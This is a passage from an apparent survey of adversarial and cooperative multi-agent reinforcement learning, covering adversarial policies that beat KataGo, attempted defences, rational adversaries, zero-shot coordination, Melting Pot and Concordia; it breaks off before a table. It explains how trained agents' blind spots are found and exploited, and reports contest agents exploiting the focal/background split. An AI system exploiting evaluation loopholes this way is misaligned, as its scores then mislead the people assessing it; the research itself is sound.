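The robots were not very good at their games, so their weaknesses might have disappeared with more skill. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. The Go program KataGo learned by self-play. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and the program searches ahead through possible continuations. Researchers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than any human.

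Wang and colleagues trained an adversary network on games against a frozen KataGo, using only the adversary's moves as training data. When the adversary searches ahead, it uses KataGo's network to predict replies. The attacker must therefore be able to run the victim's network on any position, which is more access than the robot attack required, but doesn't need to read its weights. A new adversary would lose every game against KataGo and learn little, so training started against early, weak versions of the network and moved on to stronger versions and deeper search as the adversary improved.

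The first adversary exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It left a few stones scattered in areas that KataGo controlled. KataGo, playing without search, passed too early, and the adversary then passed too. Under the computer rules used, the scattered stones stopped KataGo from scoring those areas. This adversary won 99.9% of games after training with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo.

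Wang and colleagues patched KataGo so that it couldn't pass while a useful move remained, then trained a second adversary against it. This adversary places a small group of stones, lets KataGo form a ring around them, and then encloses the ring from outside. KataGo does not respond to the danger until it is too late to save the ring, and loses a large part of the board at once.

When KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, this cyclic attack won 97.3% of games against the original network and 95.7% against the patched one, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. More search helped KataGo only a little, and the original network still lost 72% of games at 10 million visits per move.

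The adversary beats KataGo and KataGo beats any human, but the adversary plays Go badly enough to lose to amateurs, so there is a cycle here too. Wang and colleagues had made such a cycle part of their test because a program that beat KataGo by being better at Go would not have exposed a specific weakness.

The attack also worked on other strong Go programs, and human experts learned to carry it out without a computer's help. For comparison, in July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top professional, became the first person to beat KataGo in an official game, with a two-stone handicap in his favour (천, 2026, *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*). A player's average strength poorly predicts how well it does against an opponent that has studied only its mistakes.

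### Three attempts at a defence

Go should be a favourable setting for defending against attacks. The rules allow few kinds of attack, the program is far stronger than people, and the goal is clear, since a novice can learn in minutes how to answer the cyclic attack. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences by training new adversaries against each.

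| Victim | Adversary | Victim's visits | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's training compute as a share of the victim's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **KataGo 2022, no defence** | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| **KataGo, May 2023, attack positions** | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| **KataGo, December 2023, attack positions** | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
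| | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| **KataGo, May 2024, attack positions** | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| **After nine rounds of attack and defence** | Ninth-round cyclic | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| | Ninth-round cyclic | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| | New cyclic | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| **Vision transformer** | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

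The compute shares include the compute used to train any earlier adversary from which training started. Wang and colleagues first estimated that the original attack used under 14% of KataGo's compute, and the 10% given here is the later estimate.

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions that the cyclic attack produces, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. This training worked against the original adversary, which lost 94.1% of its games to the May 2023 network even when that network didn't search.

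Adversaries that trained further against the new networks found ways to beat them. One learned to build a larger, more oblong ring and won 56% of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits. The retrained adversaries' win rates at 4,096 visits rose from 47% to 65% to 75% as KataGo received more of this training. The networks were clearly not getting close to immunity, but the rise doesn't show that the training made them more vulnerable, because the adversaries differed too.

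Another adversary found a weakness that doesn't involve rings. It sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, as if it could then take one back. A rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture, and a group of the adversary's stones that had looked dead survives. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives an input that marks such forbidden moves.

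Tseng and colleagues next alternated between training the victim and the adversary for nine rounds. In each round they trained the victim until it could defend against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary until it could beat the improved victim or reached its compute limit. The victim played 18% of its training games against the frozen adversary and the rest against itself, so it would not forget how to play normal Go.

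Each new victim soon beat the adversary it had trained against in more than 95% of games at 256 visits, and usually beat earlier adversaries too. But the last adversary won 42% of games against the last victim at 65,536 visits.

Tseng and colleagues also trained a new adversary that had taken no part in the nine rounds. It started from an early checkpoint that had not yet learned the cyclic attack, but learned it during training. It won 81% of games when the victim used 512 visits, but only 4% when the victim used 4,096. The victim's own training had made it harder to attack when it had time to search. That training had also made it weaker at ordinary Go, since the original 2022 network won 66% of games against it.

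The nine rounds also showed that a failed attack doesn't prove the victim is robust. The adversaries from rounds five, six and eight did rather badly against their own victims, but the ninth adversary beat all of them. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier adversaries had got stuck during training.

KataGo and the other vulnerable programs use convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbouring patches of the board. KataGo's developer suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that the rule fails when the group forms a large ring. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly.

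The website rates this program "just shy of superhuman" at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. It still lost 78% of games to a retrained cyclic adversary, and 2.5% to the original adversary, which had never played against it. Convolutional networks are therefore not the sole cause of the weakness. The retrained adversary's total training took more than four times as much compute as the victim's, mostly because the total includes training the original KataGo adversary it started from. The retraining alone took about 410 GPU-days, compared with 563 for the victim.

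Anyone with enough computing power can train a copy of a policy that would win half its games against the original, so Tseng and colleagues judge robustness partly by how much computation an attacker needs. They also ask whether extra search lets the victim correct its mistakes, and whether a person could take over at the critical moment and easily avoid the loss. All three defences fail this last test, because an amateur can answer the cyclic attacks by capturing the small group inside the ring while there is still time.

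The adversaries' rings look to a person like minor variations on one idea, but the networks seem to learn each variation separately. Defending against a known attack took little computation, and over the nine rounds the attacking side used 18 times as much as the defending side. Tseng and colleagues think that a much larger and more varied collection of attacks might work, if researchers can find ways to generate them with less computation. They also suspect that self-play contributes to the problem, because an opponent that shares a program's blind spots never exploits them. Training against a population, as in PSRO, might help, but they did not test it.

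### Results since the Go study

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combines the two kinds of network by alternating convolutional and transformer layers. On positions from 24 games that Wang and colleagues supplied, the probability of a successful cyclic attack was 23.91% against the mixed network and 70.44% against a purely convolutional network of the same depth. The mixed network also played better in general. But recorded games are a fixed attack, and KataGo's developer had already shown that networks can learn to resist fixed attacks. The test didn't measure how the mixed network would fare against an adversary that trained against it.

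Researchers have since extended repeated attack and defence to other robots. *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) ran eight generations on a driving task and a humanoid task. In driving, the attacker wins if the car crashes or leaves the road, and the defender wins if the car completes its mission. New attacks beat old defences, new defences reversed some of the losses, and some failures persisted throughout. In the middle generations, the attackers began targeting the newest defence itself.

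The humanoid experiments also tested each attack on an undefended robot and did not score attacks that had no effect on it. Without this check, a defence would get credit for surviving harmless attacks. The study included only one eight-generation run per task, so it can't show how much the course of the contest depends on chance.

Another approach keeps the opponents fixed and searches for difficult situations. In *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, Samvelyan (2024) applied this to TiZero, a team trained to play a football video game. The method, MADRID, divides the pitch into 160 cells by ball position and stores the most revealing situation found in each. It repeatedly takes a stored situation, changes it slightly, and estimates TiZero's regret, which is roughly how much better another policy would have done from the same position. If the regret is higher, the new situation replaces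 the old one.

The search produces a map of where on the pitch the team plays badly, with examples of it mishandling the offside rule. Training an adversary usually yields one strategy that works, whereas this search is designed to find many different failures. The search needs good reference policies, because a mistake that every reference policy also makes produces no regret.

### When the adversary wrecks the shared task

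Gleave and colleagues deliberately restricted their study to zero-sum games. They point out that in a game such as driving, even the best possible policy may be exploitable, because another driver can always cause a crash. The problem is worse in a purely cooperative game, because the adversary can refuse to do its share of the work.

Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, call this self-sabotage. They illustrate it with a small cooperative game, which looks like this with simple rewards filled in. The victim picks a row, the adversary picks a column, and both receive the number in the cell:

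| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **B** | 0 | 1 | −1 |

An adversary trained to minimise the victim's reward always plays E. The victim then gets −1 whatever it does, so it can't improve, and the researcher learns only that cooperation requires a cooperative partner.

Lauffer and colleagues' solution is to require the adversary to be rational, in the sense that its policy must be the best response to at least one policy that its partner could have. Formally, if $O_i$ is the objective that agent $i$ is supposed to pursue, such as a low score for the victim, the problem becomes

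$$\max_{\pi_i} O_i(\pi_1, \ldots, \pi_m) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi_i \in \text{BR}(\pi'_{-i}) \text{ for some } \pi'_{-i}$$

where $\text{BR}(\pi'_{-i})$ is the set of best responses to $\pi'_{-i}$. The partner policy $\pi'_{-i}$ is hypothetical and need not be the victim's.

In the example, this rules out E. If the partner plays A with probability $p$, then C earns $p$ on average and D earns $1-p$. At least one of these is 0.5 or more, so E, which earns −1, is never the best choice. D is allowed because it is the best response to B, so if the victim always plays A, the adversary can play D and the victim gets 0.

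This time the victim can respond by playing B more often. If it plays A with probability $p$, its worst average result against a rational partner is the smaller of $p$ and $1-p$. Setting $p$ to 0.5 maximises this and guarantees the victim an average of 0.5. The rationality constraint makes no difference in a zero-sum game, because an adversary that minimises the victim's return is already maximising its own.

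### Base agents and manipulators

The constraint is hard to enforce directly because checking it would mean searching through every possible partner. Lauffer and colleagues' algorithm, rational policy gradient, splits the adversary's job between two networks. The base agent, which will eventually play against the victim, trains only to maximise its own reward. Its training partner, the manipulator, is trained to behave in ways that teach the base agent habits that will hurt the victim.

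One round of training works like this:

1. The base agent, with parameters $\theta$, plays with its manipulator, whose parameters are $\theta^M$. The algorithm calculates the base agent's next update, $\theta' = \theta + \alpha \nabla_\theta U(\theta, \theta^M)$, where $\alpha$ is the step size.
2. The algorithm pairs the updated base agent with the victim and measures the victim's reward.
3. It changes the manipulator in the direction that would have made the updated base agent worse for the victim. This requires calculating how the manipulator's behaviour affected the base agent's update, as LOLA does with an opponent's update.
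4. The base agent then takes its real learning step with the improved manipulator.

After training, researchers discard the manipulator.

In the small game, suppose the victim always plays A. We can leave out column E, because a base agent that maximises its own reward would learn to avoid it. The base agent plays D with probability $q$, and the manipulator plays B with probability $b$. These two agents are rewarded for matching, so the base agent's expected reward is $bq + (1-b)(1-q)$, and its slope with respect to $q$ is $2b - 1$. With $q = 0.5$, $b = 0.8$ and a step size of 0.1, the update raises $q$ to $0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.6 = 0.56$. The victim's expected reward, $1 - q$, falls from 0.5 to 0.44. With $b = 0.9$ it would fall to 0.42, so the manipulator learns to play B more often. The base agent learns to play D more often because D earns more reward with its training partner, and it never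 has a reason to play E.

A manipulator could in principle cheat by keeping the base agent in unusual situations, leaving it unable to cope with other partners. To prevent this, Lauffer and colleagues mix in a small amount of training with the base agent's test partners.

### What rational adversaries found

In a cramped *Overcooked* kitchen, a pair of agents trained by self-play scored 240. When a rational adversary replaced one of them, the score fell to 4.6, even though the adversary didn't refuse to cook. The remaining agent had learned to expect both cooks to move clockwise around the kitchen, but the adversary moved anticlockwise. Either direction works if both cooks use it, so the adversary had exposed a habit that a reasonable partner might not share.

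Lauffer and colleagues also ran attacks in a coin-collecting game. Two agents gather red or green coins, then meet, and each receives a reward of 1 if they present the same colour. Neither can see where the other is. The table shows the victims' average rewards:

| How the victim learned | In training | Ordinary adversary | Rational adversary | Rational adversary that maximises regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
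| **Self-play** | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| **With a rational adversary** | 0.65 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| **With a rational adversary that maximises regret** | 0.93 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The ordinary adversary collected no coins, so every victim scored 0 and the test could not distinguish between them. The plain rational adversary barely affected the self-play victim, which scored 0.96, but the regret version held the same victim to 0.16. A researcher who had stopped after the plain version would have missed this weakness. A victim may still do worse with other reasonable partners than it does with a rational adversary.

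The regret version uses a third agent, which learns to work well with the adversary. The adversary's reward is that agent's score minus the victim's. If the third agent scores 0.9 and the victim scores 0.2, the adversary gets 0.7. An adversary that ruins the game for both gets nothing. But an adversary that can tell its partners apart could still sabotage only the victim, so Lauffer and colleagues also keep the rationality constraint.

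Sabotage can also mislead researchers who want a varied set of policies, perhaps as training partners. One common method rewards each policy for scoring well with its own partner and badly with everyone else's. In the cramped kitchen, policies trained this way scored 240 with their own partners and 1.25 with others. The agents were standing in front of the plate dispenser so that an unfamiliar partner couldn't serve food, which could be mistaken for incompatible styles if one looked only at the scores. An earlier attempt to prevent such sabotage had the same problem, with scores of 220 and 2. With the rationality constraint, policies scored 240 with their own partners and with others, so this kitchen offers very little real variety.

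The constrained method found different styles where they existed. In a version of the coin game where agents could see each other, one pair learned to collect red coins and the other green. When agents from different pairs played together, they began with opposite colours, then adapted and collected a matching coin for part of the reward. In more complicated kitchens, agents from separate training runs of the constrained method also worked together better than agents from separate self-play runs.

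The method requires a lot of computation. Training a varied set of policies takes about twice as long as self-play, and adding manipulators roughly triples that time. Estimates of the manipulators' effect on learning are noisy and require large batches of games. Lauffer and colleagues also have no proof that the algorithm always ends with a rational policy. Their experiments used two players, and their version of Hanabi had three or four colours instead of the usual five.

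A rational partner can still be a bully. Lauffer and colleagues include a version of the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. The victim's reward comes first:

| | Adversary swerves | Adversary goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Victim swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Victim goes straight** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

The adversary always goes straight, which the constraint allows because going straight is the best response to a driver who swerves. The victim learns to always swerve, which is the safest reply to this adversary and guarantees the victim at least −1. But always swerving also rewards every other driver for going straight.

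## Testing agents with unfamiliar partners

An agent can also fail with a partner that is trying to help, just because the two learned different habits. The delivery robots in the corridor, for example, must keep to the same side. Suppose researchers train four pairs by self-play, and two pairs settle on left while the other two settle on right. Every pair scores a perfect 1. When the researchers then match agents from different pairs, only two of the six possible combinations of pairs put agents with the same habit together, so the average score falls to 1/3.

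### Coordination without practice

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) defined the problem of zero-shot coordination, in which designers separately build agents that must play a cooperative game together without practicing together first. The designers can agree in advance on a training method but not on how the agents should act. Self-driving cars from different manufacturers face a similar problem when they meet in traffic. In the related problem of ad hoc teamwork, an agent joins partners of any kind and can learn about them as it plays.

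Hu and colleagues illustrate the problem with ten levers. Two strangers each choose a lever, and both get 1 point if they choose the same one. If the levers are all alike, they can only guess, and they average 0.1 points. Now suppose matching on one of the levers earns only 0.9 points. If both strangers pick at random from the other nine, they match one time in nine and average 0.11. But there is only one 0.9 lever, so strangers who both notice this will choose it and get 0.9.

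Self-play doesn't find this solution, because two agents that train together can settle on one of the 1-point levers. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, self-play agents earned 1.0 in training and failed completely with separately trained partners. Their alternative, Other-Play, trains each agent with a randomly relabelled version of its partner:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\left[ J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)) \right]$$

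Here $J$ is the pair's expected return, and $\phi$ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, such as swapping two of the 1-point levers. If the policy is "pull lever 3", the relabelled partner pulls each of the nine 1-point levers equally often, and the pair averages 0.11. No relabelling can move the 0.9 lever, so a policy that chooses it still scores 0.9. Other-Play can't help the two robots, because left and right are interchangeable in their game and every policy averages 0.5. The robots need something from outside the game, such as a traffic law.

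When paired with separately trained partners in the card game Hanabi, Other-Play agents scored higher than self-play agents. They also scored higher with people in a preliminary test. Self-play agents tend to invent private codes. In one example, agents used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable, which no person would guess. Other-Play relabels the colours during training, which makes such a code useless.

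Other-Play needs a list of the game's symmetries, which can be very hard to compute. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by training a series of agents together, each learning to play with the agent one level below it. These agents achieved competitive results, including when paired with a bot that imitates human play. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) learns the symmetries instead. Applying eleven learned transformations to trained Hanabi policies lowered their average score only from 23.59 to 23.34 out of 25.

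Researchers now give language models the same kind of test. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) uses a version of Hanabi in which the team has only one life and loses it after a single wrong play. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) includes a repeated game in which two agents get 5 points each for choosing different options and nothing for choosing the same one. If both choose A and each expects the other to choose A again, both switch to B and score nothing, and this can continue indefinitely. In the proposed method, an agent estimates from its partner's moves how many steps ahead the partner is reasoning, so that the two don't keep making the same adjustment.

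### Cooking with people

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) tested whether self-play agents could work with people. Such agents had already beaten experts at Go and StarCraft without playing with or against people in training. Carroll and colleagues thought this was because the games were competitive. In their zero-sum example, an agent plans for its opponent's best reply and expects 3 points, but gets 7 if the opponent makes a mistake. In their cooperative example, the agent expects 8 points with its partner's help, but gets 1 if the partner makes a mistake.

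To test this, Carroll and colleagues built the simplified *Overcooked* kitchen that later studies have reused. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and serve it for 20 points. They recorded about 16 games played by pairs of people in each of five kitchen layouts and trained networks to imitate the players. They used half the recordings to make a training partner and the other half to make a "proxy human" for testing.

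Self-play agents and agents trained in a population did very well with copies of themselves but much worse with the proxy human. Agents trained with the imitation partner did better. One typical failure starts when one soup is finished and a second pot still needs onions. The best plan is for the person to fetch an onion while the agent serves the soup. If the person goes for a dish instead, the self-play agent still acts as if they will turn back for the onion, by fetching a dish too.

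With real people the pattern was the same but weaker. The agent trained with the imitation partner scored higher than the self-play agents in most kitchens, and significantly higher in some, even though the imitation model was much worse at predicting real people than at predicting the proxy. In the same study, however, a planning program that relied on an inaccurate model could do much worse than one with the right model, because the cooks got stuck.

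Later agents did better. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes CoMeDi, an agent that learned to work with partners following several different conventions. In a user study in one of the 2019 kitchens, people averaged 3.25 with an expert human partner and did better with only one agent, CoMeDi. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one kitchen and the p-value was 0.045, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. Ordinary joint training still has the original problem. In 2026, cooks trained with MAPPO got in the way of unfamiliar partners.

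### How Melting Pot works

*Overcooked* covers only games in which both players want the same thing. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán et al., 2021) extended this kind of test to many games, most with mixed incentives. Each test takes place in a substrate, the physical world and its rules. The agents under test, called focal agents, can train in the substrate as much as their designers like, but they do not train with the background population, the other agents they face in the test.

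A substrate and a background population together make a scenario, which researchers use only for testing. The agents can respond to what they see during a scenario, but their networks don't change. The first version of Melting Pot had over 80 scenarios, and Melting Pot 2.0 has over 250, built from more than 50 substrates.

In visitor mode, focal agents are outnumbered by background agents, and often have to recognise and follow their conventions. Resident mode puts focal agents in the majority and tests whether they keep cooperating when a few unfamiliar agents are present. The 2021 version also has a universalisation mode, which fills every position with copies of one policy. In a chemistry game, one method did well in training but badly in this mode because its agents had specialised and relied on others to do the remaining jobs.

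The main score, the focal per-capita return, is the average return of the focal agents. In *Allelopathic Harvest*, for example, 16 players share a field of 348 berry plants. A ripe berry is worth 2 to a player that prefers its colour and 1 to any other player. The chance that an unripe berry ripens in a given step is $5 \times 10^{-6}$ times the number of plants of its colour. If all the plants are unripe, about $348 \times 348 \times 5 \times 10^{-6} = 0.61$ berries ripen per step when every plant is green, compared with 0.20 when the field is divided equally between red, green and blue.

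In one visitor scenario, four focal players prefer red, but the twelve background players plant green. The focal players should go along with this. If one player that prefers red could eat every berry, an all-green field would give it 0.61 points per step and an evenly mixed one only 0.27. Suppose the four focal players eat these berries:

| Focal player | Red berries | Green berries | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
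| **1** | 10 | 60 | 80 |
| **2** | 5 | 80 | 90 |
| **3** | 10 | 50 | 70 |
| **4** | 0 | 60 | 60 |

Their total is 300, so the focal per-capita return is $300/4 = 75$. The background players' berries don't count towards it.

Returns vary a lot between games, so researchers rescale them to give the worst agent tested in a scenario 0 and the best 1. Often the worst is an agent that moves at random and the best is an "exploiter" trained directly on the scenario. If these two averaged 15 and 95 in the berry game, the focal players' return of 75 would become a score of $(75-15)/(95-15) = 0.75$.

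The rescaled scores can be misleading. In a coin game, random players did so badly that every trained agent seemed to do well, but Agapiou and colleagues watched the agents play and saw that none had learned to cooperate. If random play scores −90 and the best agent scores 10, an agent that earns nothing gets a rescaled score of 0.9. In one cooking scenario, the random agent beat all the trained ones because it stayed out of the way of competent background cooks.

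### Why shared rewards can backfire

Leibo and colleagues trained selfish and prosocial versions of each of three learning algorithms. Selfish agents received their own rewards, while prosocial agents shared the group's reward. Overall, the prosocial agents scored lower than the selfish agents in the test scenarios.

One reason is that a shared reward makes it harder for an agent to learn which of its actions helped, and it can produce lazy agents. In some games, prosocial agents also trained only with other cooperators, so they learned only to cooperate and defectors could exploit them. Suppose two players in the prisoner's dilemma share their rewards equally. Mutual cooperation still gives each player 3, and mutual defection still gives each 1. If one cooperates and the other defects, each gets 2.5, instead of 0 for the cooperator and 5 for the defector. Cooperating is now the better choice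 whatever the other player does, so neither agent learns to defend itself. If a prosocial agent is then tested against a defector without reward sharing, it gets 0. In Stag Hunt, a game in which cooperating is risky unless others do it too, some prosocial agents matched the selfish ones in training but did little better than chance with strangers.

The overall result had exceptions. In Clean Up, where selfish agents tend to leave the river dirty, only prosocial agents did significantly better than random. When Agapiou and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2022, prosocial agents again did worse overall but did better in several games, including versions of the prisoner's dilemma and Stag Hunt. The effect therefore depends on the game and on details of training.

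The focal score also doesn't include the background agents' returns. On average, background agents earned more around prosocial agents than around selfish ones. Cooperating can lower the focal score while raising the background agents' returns, since a defector gains by exploiting a cooperator. In the game of chicken, prosocial agents greatly increased the background agents' average return, but the returns were distributed slightly less equally, probably because not every background agent could find a cooperator to exploit.

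### The 2023 Melting Pot contest

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports that a later public contest, in which teams competed on the focal score, attracted over 600 participants. The contest used four substrates: Clean Up, Allelopathic Harvest, an eight-player prisoner's dilemma, and a game in which players claim territory. Teams could practise on 22 public scenarios, and the organisers ranked them on 51 others. Of the 23 teams in the final evaluation, 8 beat the best earlier result.

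The winner used hand-written rules for each substrate instead of machine learning, along with a standard pathfinding algorithm and a way to tell focal players from background players. Its developers watched it play and corrected its mistakes, which was practical because the games' rules were fairly easy to understand.

Teams with high focal scores often left the background agents with low returns, and the effect was particularly severe for hand-written policies. In one recorded game, two focal agents killed the only background agent, then divided the territory between themselves. The organisers had assumed that learned policies wouldn't exploit the difference between focal and background players, and hadn't planned for hand-written ones that could.

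The top two teams excelled in a few substrates and did very badly in others. Of the eight teams that Trivedi and colleagues analysed in detail, the winner had the lowest estimated ability in the prisoner's dilemma. Trivedi and colleagues concluded that they should have ranked teams separately on each substrate and used several measures of welfare. They also suspect that the final scenarios were too similar to the public ones. Teams had received scores on 12 of the 51 final scenarios during a ten-day practice phase and could adjust their agents, so those 12 were not a completely fresh test.

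### The Concordia contest

The next contest, in 2024, used language models. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, describe the results. In Concordia, players say in ordinary language what they want to do, and a program called the game master decides what happens. The contest had five substrates:

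- Friends choose a pub, but they have different favourites and a pub may close unexpectedly.
- Merchants haggle over the price of fruit.
- Workers decide whether to strike, which pays off only if enough of them join.
- Two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders.
- Contestants on a reality show play games such as the prisoner's dilemma, with time to talk before they choose.

Twenty-five teams submitted agents. Every agent ran on the same model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so that teams couldn't win by paying for a better one. The teams wrote only the code around the model, such as a memory or a procedure for weighing options. The final scenarios changed the time, place and number of players, and some included the best submissions as background players. A few scenarios used uncooperative background players to test whether agents could protect themselves.

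The agents averaged 0.426 on a scale from 0, the lowest possible score, to 1, the highest. Only five did significantly better than a baseline called the "rational agent". Before the contest, Smith and colleagues labelled each scenario with the skills they thought it required. Agents scored 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Persuasion was the main skill that separated the top agents from the baseline.

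These scores are weak evidence about the language models of 2026, because Gemma 2 was small even by 2024 standards and sometimes failed to produce a meaningful answer. Several teams also reported much higher scores in the practice phase, so they may have fitted their agents to the practice scenarios. The final evaluation had only 14 scenarios. The contest also tested models only with other models, whereas in Cooperate to Compete they negotiate with people.

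### The Alignment League

In *The Alignment League Benchmark*, the independent research lab Softmax instead placed policies that people had submitted into random teams, to find the agents that made their teams do better. The league's first game was *Cogs vs Clips*, in which a team of robots called Cogs gathers resources on an asteroid and defends itself against automated machines called Clips. The Cogs could communicate only through movement and a few emoji, so they had to show their intentions in ways that an unfamiliar partner could understand.

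A later version turned the game into a contest for territory with four roles. Miners collect resources, Aligners capture neutral junctions, Scramblers disrupt enemy ones, and Scouts explore. No role can succeed alone. Softmax's *CoGames*, the software package for the league, explains an early scoring rule called value over replacement policy:

$$\text{VORP} = \text{average score with the candidate} - \text{average score without it}$$

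If teams drawn from the other submissions average 40 points, and teams that include the candidate average 46, the candidate's score is +6. This measures an agent's contribution more directly than the team total, which can be high even if the agent does little. But the score also depends on the other submissions. If most of them keep left in corridors, a capable agent that keeps right may get a negative score, and its score could rise later just because new submissions also keep right. All members of a team also receive the same number of points, so agents have no incentive in the game to betray a teammate.

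Softmax does not appear to have published a study of the league's results. PyPI's *cogames* (2026) lists the package as retired since May 2026, and Softmax did not move *Cogs vs Clips* to the package's successor, Coworld. Softmax now runs leagues in which people and their coding agents compete at many games. One of these games, Softmax's *Trick Taking*, also uses unfamiliar partners. Four players controlled by language models play card games such as Spades without talking, and the server draws new partnerships for every episode.

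### Who chooses the partners

All these scores are averages over partners that the evaluators chose. Suppose 80% of the background robots in the corridor keep left. A robot that always keeps left scores 0.8, and one that always keeps right scores 0.2. If another laboratory chooses mostly robots that keep right, the ranking reverses, although neither policy has changed. A robot that watches its partner first and then adapts could do well in both tests, if the game is long enough.

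A varied pool of partners can still leave out ordinary behaviour. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an *Overcooked* kitchen with both onions and tomatoes. Tomato soup took many extra steps there, so every policy in the training pool cooked onions. When an agent trained with that pool played with a person who wanted to cook tomato soup, it spoiled the person's plan. Testing the agent with more partners from the same pool would not have revealed the problem.

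Playing more episodes would not solve this problem either. The 2023 contest ran 80 episodes for each submission, which gives a more precise average for the chosen background agents but no information about other partners. Suppose 2% of the partners that an agent will eventually meet would cause a serious failure. A test with 20 partners drawn at random has a $0.98^{20}$, or 67%, chance of including none of them.

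Designers choose partners deliberately rather than drawing them at random. For Melting Pot, they usually start with a behaviour, reward a network for producing it, and join several such behaviours with a short script. One Clean Up bot, for example, cleans only when others are cleaning. They then play 10 to 30 episodes with each bot and reject any bot that doesn't behave as intended. This produces a useful set of bots with recognisable behaviours, but only behaviours that somebody thought to include. Concordia and the Alignment League used other teams' submissions as partners, which left less of the choice to the organisers. But the submissions to each contest were all built for that contest, and Concordia's all ran on the same model.

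A poor score with one reasonable partner can be more informative than a good average because it identifies a partner that the agent can't handle. Training a rational adversary, as Lauffer and colleagues did, can find such partners without anyone having to imagine them first, but it doesn't estimate how often the agent would meet them.

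## Policies built to be understood

A bad score with an unfamiliar partner shows that a policy has a weakness but not what causes it. Researchers can make the cause easier to find by building a readable policy. They can either give the network a concept bottleneck (a layer of human-named features) or replace it with a decision tree, which chooses each action through a short series of comparisons.

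### Concepts in robot tag

Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested named features in a game of tag between two equal teams of robots, attackers and defenders. A robot can tag an opponent that is nearby and in front of it, which removes that opponent from play. The attackers win if any of them reaches a goal, and the defenders win if they tag every attacker or time runs out.

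Only the defenders learn, using MAPPO, while the attackers follow scripts. In each game, the attackers are equally likely to approach along the left side, approach along the right side, or move at random, with some added noise.

A defender's policy has four parts:

1. An encoder turns the observation $o$ (every robot's position, velocity, orientation and tagged status) into a list of internal numbers $x$.
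2. A concept layer $c(x)$ predicts the named concepts from $x$.
3. An optional residual layer $r(x)$ passes on some extra numbers that have no names.
4. The final layers choose an action from $c(x)$ and $r(x)$ alone.

The five concepts are:

| Concept | What the defender predicts |
|---|---|
| **Range** | Whether an attacker is close enough to tag |
| **Strategy** | Whether the attackers are going left, going right or moving at random |
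| **Target** | Which attacker to pursue |
| **Orientation** | The angle to each attacker |
| **Position** | Where each attacker is, relative to the defender |

During training, a program computes the true value $v_i$ of each concept, and the algorithm maximises

$$L = L_{\text{MAPPO}} - 10 \sum_i L_i(v_i, \hat v_i)$$

where $\hat v_i$ is the predicted value and $L_i$ is the penalty for getting it wrong. For orientation and position, the penalty is the squared error. For the other concepts it is a classification penalty that gives more weight to difficult cases, because some categories are rare.

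Without a residual layer, the final layers can't use anything that the list of concepts leaves out. With one, they could ignore the concepts and get the same information from the unnamed numbers. Zabounidis and colleagues try to prevent this by whitening, which transforms the concept and residual values in each training batch so that they are no longer correlated:

$$X' = D \Lambda^{-1/2} D^{T} (X - \mu)$$

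Here $X$ holds the values, $\mu$ is their average, $D$ gives the directions in which they vary together, and $\Lambda$ gives how much they vary in each direction. Full whitening tends to destabilise training, so the researchers stopped after two steps of an approximate method, which removes only part of the correlation.

They compared three kinds of defender. One had all five concepts and no residual. Another had range, strategy and target plus a residual, and the third was an ordinary network without concepts. In two-against-two games, the first passed 13 named numbers to its final layers, the second passed 9 named and 23 unnamed numbers, and the third passed 128 unnamed ones. These are the defenders' win rates:

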